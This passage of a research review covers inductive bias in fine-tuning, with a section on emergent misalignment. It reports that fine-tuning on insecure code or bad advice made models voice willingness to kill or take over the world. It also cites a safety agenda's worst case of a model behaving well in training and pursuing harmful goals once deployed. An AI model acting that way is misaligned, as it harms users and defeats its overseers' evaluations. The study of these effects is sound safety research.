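In the grammar experiments, sentences that tested neither rule helped determine which rule a network learned. Engineers first train a large pretrained model on a huge general collection, such as text from the web, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, so almost none of its training directly tests the rules for that task. When the fine-tuning examples fit more than one rule, which one the model learns depends on what it learned during pretraining as well as on its architecture and optimiser.

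These sources of bias are hard to separate. Researchers can draw a new network's weights at random and measure which functions its architecture favours. But a pretrained model starts its next task from weights produced by particular data, and usually only one such set exists. If the model prefers one rule to another, the architecture may favour the preferred rule, or the pretraining text may have contained many examples of it.

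### How pretraining changes the cost of a solution

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive the exact effect of pretraining in diagonal linear networks. Such a network predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, but each coefficient is a product of weights from two layers, like the squared weights in the one-equation problem. They train the network on one task, reset its second layer to a chosen size and train it on a second task. When the training steps are very small, the network reaches the set of coefficients that fits the second task with the smallest total implicit penalty. The penalty on each coefficient can depend on how large pretraining made the coefficient for the same input.

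Suppose the second task is the earlier problem w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and pretraining left coefficients of 16 on the first input and 1 on the second. The table shows three limiting cases of the theory.

| Effect of pretraining | What fine-tuning minimises | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, features change freely | \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| None, features stay fixed | w₁² + w₂² | (1, 2) | 1 |
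| Full, features stay fixed | w₁²/16 + w₂²/1 | (4, 0.5) | 4 |

All three solutions fit the fine-tuning example perfectly. The sizes of the starting weights determine which case applies. If they are very large, for instance, pretraining has no effect and the network behaves as in the second row.

Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network cannot fully prefer both using few inputs and using the inputs that mattered in pretraining. If the penalty on a coefficient is inversely proportional to its pretrained size, the penalty must also grow with the square of the coefficient, which removes the preference for few inputs. Starting with smaller weights in the first layer than in the second can partly preserve both preferences. This initialisation helps most when the new task needs only a few of the features that pretraining found.

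In these networks, the relative size of the two layers at the start does not affect the function that pretraining learns, but it does affect the result of fine-tuning. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute the same function but have different biases on the next task, and testing that function would not reveal the difference.

The researchers looked for the same effects in a ResNet, which they pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset and fine-tuned on the other two. Over 50 random choices of classes, smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests. However, the individual settings did not always rank in the expected order, and the researchers did not control how many features the two tasks shared.

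### Using earlier data to set the bias

If earlier data create a bias, engineers can choose data that create a useful one. Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). They briefly trained transformers on artificial languages, a step they call pre-pretraining, before training them on ordinary text. Some of these languages consist of matched brackets, where each opening bracket needs a closing one later in the string, much as a subject needs a verb.

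Training first on languages with nested dependencies of this kind lowered the later loss on English more than other artificial languages or the same amount of additional English did. For a billion-parameter model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), it gave the same loss with a third fewer tokens and better results on tests of grammar. Attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between positions) that formed during the bracket training remained important for those tests.

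The bracket strings contain no English words, so the benefit must come from structure they share with English. The experiment changes a model's bias without changing its architecture, which few studies of pretrained models do. But large models now train on thousands of times as much text, and the advantage may shrink when the English text already contains so many examples of nesting.

### Measuring a learned bias

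*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure the bias that a pretrained model brings to new tasks. The method, called an inductive bias probe, starts from a world model, a set of states and rules that might underlie the pretraining data. The researchers generate many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and examine how the copies extrapolate. If the model's bias matches the world model, each copy should give the same answer for two inputs that correspond to the same state, and the copies should be able to give different answers for inputs in different states.

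In their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, where a state consists of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The transformer predicted the orbits accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on planets, and its predictions were poor. A search for a formula that fitted these predictions did not find Newton's law, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas it found made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned separate rules of thumb for its task rather than Newtonian mechanics.

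The result shows that a model can learn to predict accurately during pretraining without acquiring a bias towards the law behind the data. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents internally, because the probe measures the model together with a fine-tuning method. In Anguita and colleagues' theory, the same pretrained features can have a strong influence or none, depending on how fine-tuning begins.

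### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known surprise in fine-tuning in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want.

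Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they drew interesting behaviour from the model, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues did not see the effect in two controls, where they fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. In the second control the code was still insecure and only the request changed, so the insecure code cannot explain the effect by itself. A network trained from scratch on 6,000 programs would have no way to connect the user's purpose with violence or world domination, so the connection must come from earlier training.

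The training examples fit at least two rules, one narrow (write insecure code when someone asks for code) and one broad (behave harmfully). In their 2026 paper *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why fine-tuning finds the broad one. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced models that were harmful in general. To make a model learn the narrow rule and give bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for changing its answers on other subjects.

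The broad solution was more efficient than the narrow one, reaching a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when random changes disturbed it. The broad solution also altered the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that it acts on a distinction the model already uses often.

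Efficiency corresponds to the preference for small weights in simpler networks, and stability corresponds to the preference for flat solutions. Both solutions start from the same pretrained model, so comparing them avoids some of the usual problems with flatness. However, these quantities could be measured only after both solutions had been found. The measures would count as a predictive theory only if they could identify the preferred rule in new cases.

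### Replications in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and reproduced the effect. They then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters, giving each 240 neutral sentences to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described a murder after training on insecure code. Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10, with 10 the most aligned.

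Any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, so Schreiber and Goldstein compared the scores of models fine-tuned on insecure code with those of models fine-tuned on secure code. The table shows the secure-code score minus the insecure-code score for the five models with a statistically significant effect in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
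| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The broader change came late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before the change appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping training early prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance.

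This complicates the claim that narrow misalignment is hard to learn, because these models passed through a narrow stage without a special penalty. The two results are compatible if the narrow solution is easy to reach but further training moves the model away from it. Early stopping may also hide a change already under way. Under prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved like the model trained on secure code.

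Smaller models that show no effect from one data set may still be affected by another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a model with 32 billion parameters gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42 per cent of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models across several data sets and finds that their susceptibility spans almost the full range of its measure. Capability scores fell by about six points in two of the models, so part of their apparent misalignment may be a loss of ability.

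Small details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect was explained by the difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### Predicting which prompts are affected

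Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is an ordinary case of generalisation from similar examples. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) for each fine-tuning prompt and averaged them. They then measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from this average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average drew more harmful answers. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

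This correlation makes individual prompts look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues computed it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between prompts. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could make the answers much more or less harmful, and distance hardly predicted the change. A direction they fitted to the activations predicted it better, but fitting that direction requires harmfulness scores from a model that has already gone through the fine-tuning.

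Their experiments on format are more convincing because the content of the training data stayed the same. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The rate of misalignment was on average 52.5 per cent lower with the code format than with the advice format. Most of their test questions come from ordinary chat, which resembles requests for advice more than requests for code.

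Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that all these models share one internal "misalignment direction", on which Soligo, Turner and colleagues built their analysis. For one model, the directions produced by training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical directions), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The medically trained model gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, while removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. A shared direction may explain generalisation among similar data sets, but not every case.

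Their case against a second explanation, that fine-tuning gives the model a general "evil persona", is weaker. They told unmodified models to act evil and found an average correlation with distance of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But that average combines correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69, and for one of the four models the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning.

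### Similar models and specialised biases

Other evidence suggests that the choice of architecture often makes little difference. Simon, Kunin and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images given the same computation, data and training recipe. In 2024 Huijie Zhang and colleagues found that diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, produced nearly identical pictures from the same initial noise even when their architectures differed.

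Different models can also have similar internal representations. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that better language models represent the world more like vision models do, and that the similarity grows with size, possibly because text and pictures describe the same world. But Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The diffusion result is less open to this objection because it comes from comparing the generated pictures themselves.

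In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found differences that these comparisons could miss. They trained more than 6,000 small transformers, with 40 to 120 million parameters, on seven collections of English text, computer code and school mathematics. Some of these models used fixed activation functions, learned earlier on one of the collections, instead of the usual ones. Each of these models received only 128 numbers from the earlier training.

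Curves learned on a dataset always improved results on it. Curves learned on ordinary text usually helped with code too and did no harm in mathematics, but curves learned on mathematics made models worse at language and code. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 1.3 per cent for models trained on all question types and by 3.5 to 7.5 per cent for models trained on only one. Curves learned on text with shuffled tokens worked very badly, so the useful ones must capture more than token frequencies.

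To measure the bias before training, Teney and colleagues kept all the inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back. Accuracy in mathematics was 22.3 per cent with standard activation functions and 39.5 per cent with learned ones. When they trained the whole model, the accuracies were 86.2 and 87.0 per cent. A large difference in starting bias can therefore lead to only a small difference in final accuracy, which may be why models with different architectures often perform similarly.

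The two sets of findings also concern different comparisons. Architectures that engineers have refined for general use may share most of their biases and still be slightly wrong for any one kind of data. The models that Teney and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold in large ones. Their curves also come from data, so the experiment moves information from earlier training into the architecture, which shows how hard it can be to distinguish architectural bias from learned information.

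### Why safety researchers want a predictive theory

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists inductive bias as a research priority. Its *Learning Theory* agenda describes a worst case in which a model behaves well throughout training and pursues harmful goals once in use. AISI asks which optimisers and architectures make deceptive behaviour more likely, and whether measurements during training could warn of it. It also asks for a mathematical limit on how fast further fine-tuning can erase a model's safety training.

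In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly all current alignment methods, including training on human preferences, change the data and so affect the model's internal workings only indirectly. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Engineers can predict a model's test loss from its size and data, as chemists can predict the yield of a reaction, but unlike chemists, they do not know the properties of the product in advance. Because models with the same loss can generalise differently, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that evaluation alone cannot establish safety.

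Studies of emergent misalignment support this conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced misaligned behaviour but did not eliminate it. The remaining misaligned behaviour appeared only in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts, so a test without those contexts would have missed it.

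A mathematical theory may not be the only solution. Early stopping prevented most of the effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, and using it required no theory of inductive bias. However, they chose when to stop by testing for kinds of harm they already had in mind. A theory would be most valuable for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

### Causes that large models mix together

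Large models usually differ from smaller ones in several ways besides size. In Schreiber and Goldstein's data, misalignment correlated with size (0.67), but the two models with a consistent effect also differ from the smaller ones in pretraining data, design and later training, any of which could contribute. The sample has only 13 models, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3.1 with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is more informative because the two models are the same size, but the base model has not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base model's misalignment scores were about half as large, so size alone cannot explain the effect. The comparison does not show which part of the further training matters.

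Researchers can also vary the pretraining data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four versions of the data. Models from all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, even those that had been the least misaligned beforehand. The differences between the versions are therefore unlikely to be the cause, but something in the pretraining data common to all four could be.

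To separate the causes, researchers would have to pretrain many models, change one factor at a time and repeat each run with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues could do this because their models were small. For the largest models, researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. The variation between those runs does not show how much repeating the pretraining would change the result.

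## Why the findings do not combine into one theory

Many findings are consistent with the idea that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. But researchers measure simplicity in different ways, and the same function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Researchers have also proved that some natural candidates for a general theory cannot work, even for very small models.

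### Parity, majority and a single input

The table compares three functions of seven yes-or-no inputs on five measures of complexity. One function copies the first input. Majority returns "yes" if at least four inputs are "yes", and parity returns "yes" if an odd number are.

| Measure | Copy one input | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length (characters) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Alternatives in the shortest either-or formula | 1 | 35 | 64 |
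| Degree | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 2.19 | 7 |
| Leap | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The programs are the Python expressions `x[0]`, `sum(x)>3` and `sum(x)%2`, where x is a list of zeros and ones. An either-or formula lists the cases where the answer is "yes". Majority needs one alternative for each of the 35 possible groups of four "yes" inputs, and parity needs one for each of the 64 input combinations with an odd number of "yes" values. Degree is the number of inputs in the largest product needed to express the function, with each input written as +1 or −1. Parity is the product of all seven inputs. Majority also contains that product, but the product carries only about 10 per cent of majority's total squared weight.

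Copying is the simplest function, or tied for simplest, by all five measures. Majority and parity are equally simple by program length but equally complex by degree, where both have the maximum for a function of seven inputs. Majority is as simple as copying by leap.

Parity is much harder to learn by gradient descent than its short program would suggest. Suppose the seven inputs are hidden among 100. Under Abbe and colleagues' conjecture relating leap to training time, copying and majority each take about ten thousand steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, while parity takes about 10¹⁴. Neither a preference for short programs nor a preference for low degree can explain this difference, since majority and parity have programs of equal length and the same degree.

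Researchers have occasionally applied several measures to the same networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with random networks, and some functions were simple by one measure but not by another. Chang and colleagues reported two measures for CLIP, and only one indicated that smoothing the model's units had strengthened its simplicity bias.

Any preference is a preference for simplicity under some measure, and Ebtekar and colleagues explain how to construct that measure. For any prior, there is a code in which a function with weight P takes about log₂(1/P) bits to describe. If a learner gives the cubic from the 0-to-18 problem a weight of 1/2 and the straight line a weight of 1/1,024, the cubic takes one bit to describe and the line takes ten. An experiment can therefore test a claim about simplicity only if the researchers choose the measure before they see which functions the network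 learns.

### No exact formula for one ReLU unit

Researchers could avoid choosing a measure in advance by working out what training minimises. For a linear model, gradient descent from zero returns the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, so the norm is the measure. For non-linear networks, they hope to find a similar function R of the weights, such that training always returns the perfect fit with the smallest R. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no useful R exists even for a single ReLU unit.

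Their unit computes max(0, w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of at least three inputs. Training minimises squared error in infinitely small steps, starting from zero weights. In their main example, the training set is

(3, −1, 0) → 16, (4, 2, 0) → 18, (0, γ, γ) → 0,

where γ is a number that the researchers vary. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples perfectly for any s that is zero or negative, whatever the value of γ. But the s that training reaches does depend on γ.

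| γ | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training, the unit's output on the example with label 0 is positive, so gradient descent lowers the last weight. When this output reaches zero, the ReLU's gradient becomes zero, so the example no longer affects the weights. The other two examples have a zero in the last position, so the last weight stops changing. A larger γ makes the last weight fall further before it stops.

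If R existed, every final point in the table would have to minimise R among the perfect fits, so all the points would tie, with the same value of R. Rotating the training inputs rotates the final weights, and multiplying the labels by a positive number scales the weights by the same number, so the same ties occur throughout the space of weights. Two nearby weight vectors of equal length both tie with a common third vector, so R can depend only on length. R also cannot fall as the length increases, yet it returns to the same value at an endless series of greater lengths. It must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, and a constant R does not favour any solution.

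This proof rules out every function of the weights, while Razin and Cohen's matrix example ruled out only norms. The proof depends on the flat part of the ReLU. If the unit's output always rises with w·x, each label determines w·x exactly, and training again finds the perfect fit nearest to the starting point.

Vardi and Shamir also show that an approximate description is possible. During training, the distance from the current weights to any perfect fit w* never increases. Since the weights start at zero, that distance starts at ‖w*‖, so the final weights can be at most twice as long as the shortest perfect fit. In the example with γ = 5, their length is about 5.103, less than 0.1 per cent above the minimum of 5.099. The norm is therefore still a very good guide to the size of the weights, but it is a worse guide to the unit's output on unusual inputs. At (0, 0, −1), the shortest solution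 predicts 0, while the trained unit predicts about 0.21.

A formula could also include the training data, as long as it does so simply. Without that condition, R could be 0 for whatever weights training returned and 1 for all others, which would predict nothing.

For a unit with an additional output weight v, training keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so if both layers start near zero they end up with almost equal norms. Vardi and Shamir argue that this balance is the only bias a function of the weights can express for such a network. This part of their argument relies on an assumption about where training ends when it starts very close to zero. Their simulations support the assumption, but they did not prove it.

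### Generalisation that no penalty explains

In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) asked whether an implicit penalty can explain good generalisation in problems where good generalisation is already guaranteed. They studied stochastic convex optimisation, in which the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped or flat) function of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent uses each of T examples once and returns the average of the weights across its steps. If the weights stay within distance B of zero, the slope of the loss never exceeds ρ, and the step size is suitable, then the expected loss is on average at most Bρ/√T above the best possible. For B = ρ = 1 and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01.

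Earlier work had shown that choosing any weights that fit the data can fail in this setting, while adding an explicit penalty can succeed. These results might suggest that stochastic gradient descent works because it applies a penalty implicitly.

To show that no single penalty describes the method on all problems, Dauber and colleagues use pairs of losses that share some minimum points. One loss is half the squared distance to the horizontal line w₂ = 1. From (0, 0), gradient descent goes straight up to (0, 1). The other loss is the smallest value of

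½[(w₁ − a)² + (w₁ − a)(w₂ − 1) + (w₂ − 1)²]

over all a ≥ 0. Its minimum points are on the same line, to the right of (0, 1) and including it. But the slope at the start also pushes the weights sideways, and with very small steps gradient descent ends near (0.19, 1). Both end points minimise both losses, so a penalty that explained both results would have to be equally low at each. If the penalty is strongly convex, as squared length is, it is lower still halfway between them, where both losses are also at their minimum. Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to all penalties that meet mild conditions. For each one, there is a problem on which some other solution has a lower penalty and no higher training loss.

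The penalty might instead depend on the source of the data, though not on the particular sample. A problem constructed to test this has about as many weights as examples. Each example pushes one pair of weights in one of two directions, chosen at random, until the pair reaches a region where both possible losses are flat. The final weights therefore reflect the random choices. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, two samples can lead to solutions that differ by roughly 0.01 in each of thousands of pairs, which puts them a total distance of roughly 1 apart. Both solutions fit both samples equally well, but a strongly convex penalty can be smallest at only one of them.

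Dauber and colleagues show that a penalty with enough ties to allow all these solutions would often allow too many to explain generalisation. They consider all solutions that do at least as well as the actual result on both training loss and penalty. For some data sources, this set is so rich under any penalty that, on another convex problem, it could contain a solution that fits 2T examples perfectly and still has a positive expected loss. The loss they prove is tiny, about 0.00002 for steps of 2/√T, but it does not shrink as T grows.

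This standard is demanding because all the solutions in the set might generalise well on the original problem. Dauber and colleagues chose it because they wanted the penalty to explain generalisation without relying on other facts about the problem. The result also requires at least roughly as many weights as examples. With far more examples than weights, uniform convergence guarantees a small generalisation gap for every solution within a fixed distance of zero. Whether a strongly convex penalty can describe the method in that case remains open.

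In these constructions, stochastic gradient descent is stable: changing one training example has little effect on the result. This stability could explain why it generalises. By contrast, Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier has an identifiable implicit bias but no useful uniform convergence bound. Neither an implicit penalty nor uniform convergence explains every learner that generalises well.

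### From simple classes to simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues find a different problem in recent explanations of deep learning. According to these explanations, training favours some of the functions that fit the data perfectly, and those functions should generalise well because they are simple. This resembles the classical argument for small classes of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for simple individual functions.

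A class can be small even if every function in it is complicated. Suppose a researcher writes down 1,000 random tables of yes-or-no answers before seeing any data, then collects 10,000 examples. The countable bound with equal weights gives a 95 per cent chance that no table's expected error exceeds its training error by more than 2.3 percentage points. The guarantee would be the same for 1,000 very short rules. In 1978 Judea Pearl called the simplicity of a class's members "only incidental" to such arguments.

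The random tables would probably all have training errors near 50 per cent, so the guarantee would be true but useless for prediction. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, however, the gap equals the expected error. The no-free-lunch results show that no theorem can guarantee a low expected error without assumptions about the target, so a classical theorem cannot supply what the new explanations lack.

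Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several assumptions that might fill this gap. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen treats a preference for simple laws of nature as a basic principle of inductive reasoning. As an explanation of deep learning, the assumption that the world is simple is very general and hard to test. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but that would not explain why machine learning succeeds.

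Data sets may also be simple because people select, sort and standardise the examples. This is plausible for curated photographs but less so for text collected from the web with little preparation.

A more modest approach is to look for suitable structure in one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025) attribute the success of image networks to statistical regularities in real images, including correlations among many pixels and power-law patterns. Other work by Teney and colleagues suggests that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some tabular data. This approach is the easiest to test, but it means giving up the idea that simplicity is a good guide everywhere.

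Defenders of soft inductive biases can reply that the countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds already provide the missing theorem, because they apply to individual functions. Researchers can measure the length of a compressed network instead of assuming that the data are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that choosing a prior reintroduces the assumption, because the bound is tight only if the prior suits the learning problem.

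The reply is correct that theorems connect individual functions to their expected error. But these theorems give a stronger guarantee for a function that was assigned a high weight in advance, whether or not it is simple in any ordinary sense. If a researcher had chosen a code with short descriptions for unusual cubics, and one of those cubics had fitted the data, its guarantee would have been just as strong. It is still unexplained why the functions that networks learn from real data have short descriptions in the codes that researchers actually use.

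### No single error outside the training distribution

All these arguments concern new data from the same source as the training data. Even a perfect test score reveals very little about how a model will behave on data from elsewhere. *Position* uses "saturation regime" for cases in which many models reach the lowest possible test loss but still behave differently. The small transformers that balanced a's and b's at different rates are an example.

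Very rare text contributes almost nothing to a language model's average test loss. Suppose that after a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, the correct continuation has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. A model that swaps these probabilities prefers the wrong continuation, but its average loss is less than one ten-billionth higher than that of a model that predicts them correctly.

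*Position* uses such swaps to prove that low loss alone cannot guarantee in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier researchers had described an artificial text source for which a perfect predictor learns in this way, given enough examples. Another model's average loss can be as close as one likes to the perfect predictor's, yet the model can still give the wrong answer after long prompts of this type. Longer prompts are rarer, so changing the answers to them raises the average loss less. Trained models' ability to learn in context must therefore depend partly on their inductive biases.

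A researcher studying ordinary test error only has to choose a loss function, but one studying error on data from another source must also specify how that source differs from the training source. If the new source produces no input more than k times as often as the training source does, the expected error is at most k times as high. For example, when k is 10, a classifier with a test error of 1 per cent on the training source is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time on the new one. If the new source produces inputs that the training source never does, no finite k is large enough and this bound gives no guarantee.

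It may be unclear which of two classifiers has the lower error outside the training distribution unless the change in the data is specified. Repainting photographs in random styles raises the error of a classifier that relies on texture, while close-ups that cut off an object's outline raise the error of one that relies on shape.

Specifying the new inputs may still not be enough to bound the error. The three observations on the 0-to-18 problem do not determine f(0), so any bound on the error there would need a further assumption about the correct answer. Predicting the network's answer does not require that assumption. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues could predict that some networks would return x₂ even though the target was x₁x₂. A theory of inductive bias might therefore predict a network's behaviour where no theorem could guarantee that the behaviour is right.

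### Which obstacles are permanent

The mathematical obstacles are permanent, but they rule out only some kinds of theory. The proof for a single ReLU unit rules out an exact formula that uses only the weights. The results on convex problems rule out penalties that would guarantee generalisation without further facts about the problem. Neither rules out approximate formulas that include the data. The exact formula for the kernel regime already includes the data through its eigenvalues, so the same function can be simple for one data source and complex for another.

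Measures of simplicity disagree partly because researchers define simplicity differently. They can resolve that part by naming the measure they use, just as they can make a claim about unfamiliar data precise by stating which data they mean. Neither step shows which measure best predicts what networks learn. Finding that out requires experiments in which several functions fit the training data and the measures differ on which is simplest. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Chang and colleagues did not design their comparisons to test this.

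The most important missing measurements are probably those of the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect any explanation of the bias towards simple functions to depend on specific properties of deep learning and of natural data. They note that researchers can inspect every training example and still lack a simple description of the distribution the examples came from. In many cases, though, networks seem to learn from only a few statistics of the data. Researchers do not yet know which statistics these are, or whether they differ between models and stages of training.

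## Singular learning theory as a candidate framework

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001, measures how much of the weight space fits the data almost as well as a given solution. This measure depends on the data as well as the weights, so it is not ruled out by Vardi and Shamir's proof, which applies only to formulas that use the weights alone. The theory describes Bayesian learners, and its central formula shows how they trade accuracy against the volume of weight space.

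### Why counting parameters misleads

Classical statistics usually assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different weights always give different predictions and that every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order. A straight line with an adjustable slope and intercept is regular. The standard measure of complexity for a regular model with d parameters is d/2.

Neural networks break both conditions, which makes them singular models. For example, in a unit that outputs a·tanh(wx), the weight w affects the output only when a is nonzero. The number of parameters that affect the output therefore varies across weight space. This redundancy alone does not explain generalisation, because networks can still fit random labels.

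### Volume near a solution

Suppose a solution w* has the lowest loss in its neighbourhood. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. If there is one weight and the loss is w², these weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4).

| Permitted excess loss ε | Width for loss w² | Width for loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
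| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Watanabe proved that for a very general class of models the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower value means more volume near the solution. The multiplicity m is a whole number that matters mainly when two solutions have the same λ. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's definition from a whole model to a single solution. They also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error ε is halved.

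In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 at every solution, so it is 1 for the two-weight loss w₁² + w₂². For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which also has two weights, λ is only 1/4 at the origin.

The learning coefficient λ differs from curvature. The loss 100w² is a hundred times as sharp as w², but both have λ = 1/2, because curvature changes only the constant c. For the ReLU unit with aw = 1, λ is 1/2 at every solution, although rescaling a and w changes the sharpness. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables affects λ, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness does not apply to λ.

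### The free-energy formula

For a Bayesian learner, the posterior probability of a region around w* is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe's formula for large n is

F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·ln n.

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With n examples, the learner can hardly distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The region therefore contributes a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m is 1. Multiplying this by the probability of the data, e^(−nLₙ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the formula. It omits a small term for the multiplicity and terms that stay bounded as n grows, including the effect of the prior.

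Suppose one solution has λ = 1/2 and a flatter one has λ = 1/4. If they have the same loss, the flatter solution is n^(1/4) times as probable, up to constants. With 10,000 examples, this is a factor of ten. Now suppose the flatter solution's loss is higher by 0.001. The logarithm of its advantage is then

0.25·ln n − 0.001·n.

With 1,000 examples, the flatter solution is still about twice as probable. The preference reverses near 1,900 examples, and with 10,000 the more accurate solution is about 2,200 times as probable. A Bayesian learner can therefore move suddenly from a flatter solution to a more accurate one as data accumulate.

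*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values of λ and the loss for a small network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. One solution represents five of the six inputs, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another represents all six, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. Representing the sixth input constrains three more parameters, and each adds 1/2 to λ. With these values in the formula and the constants ignored, the preferred solution changes from the first to the second at about 445 examples.

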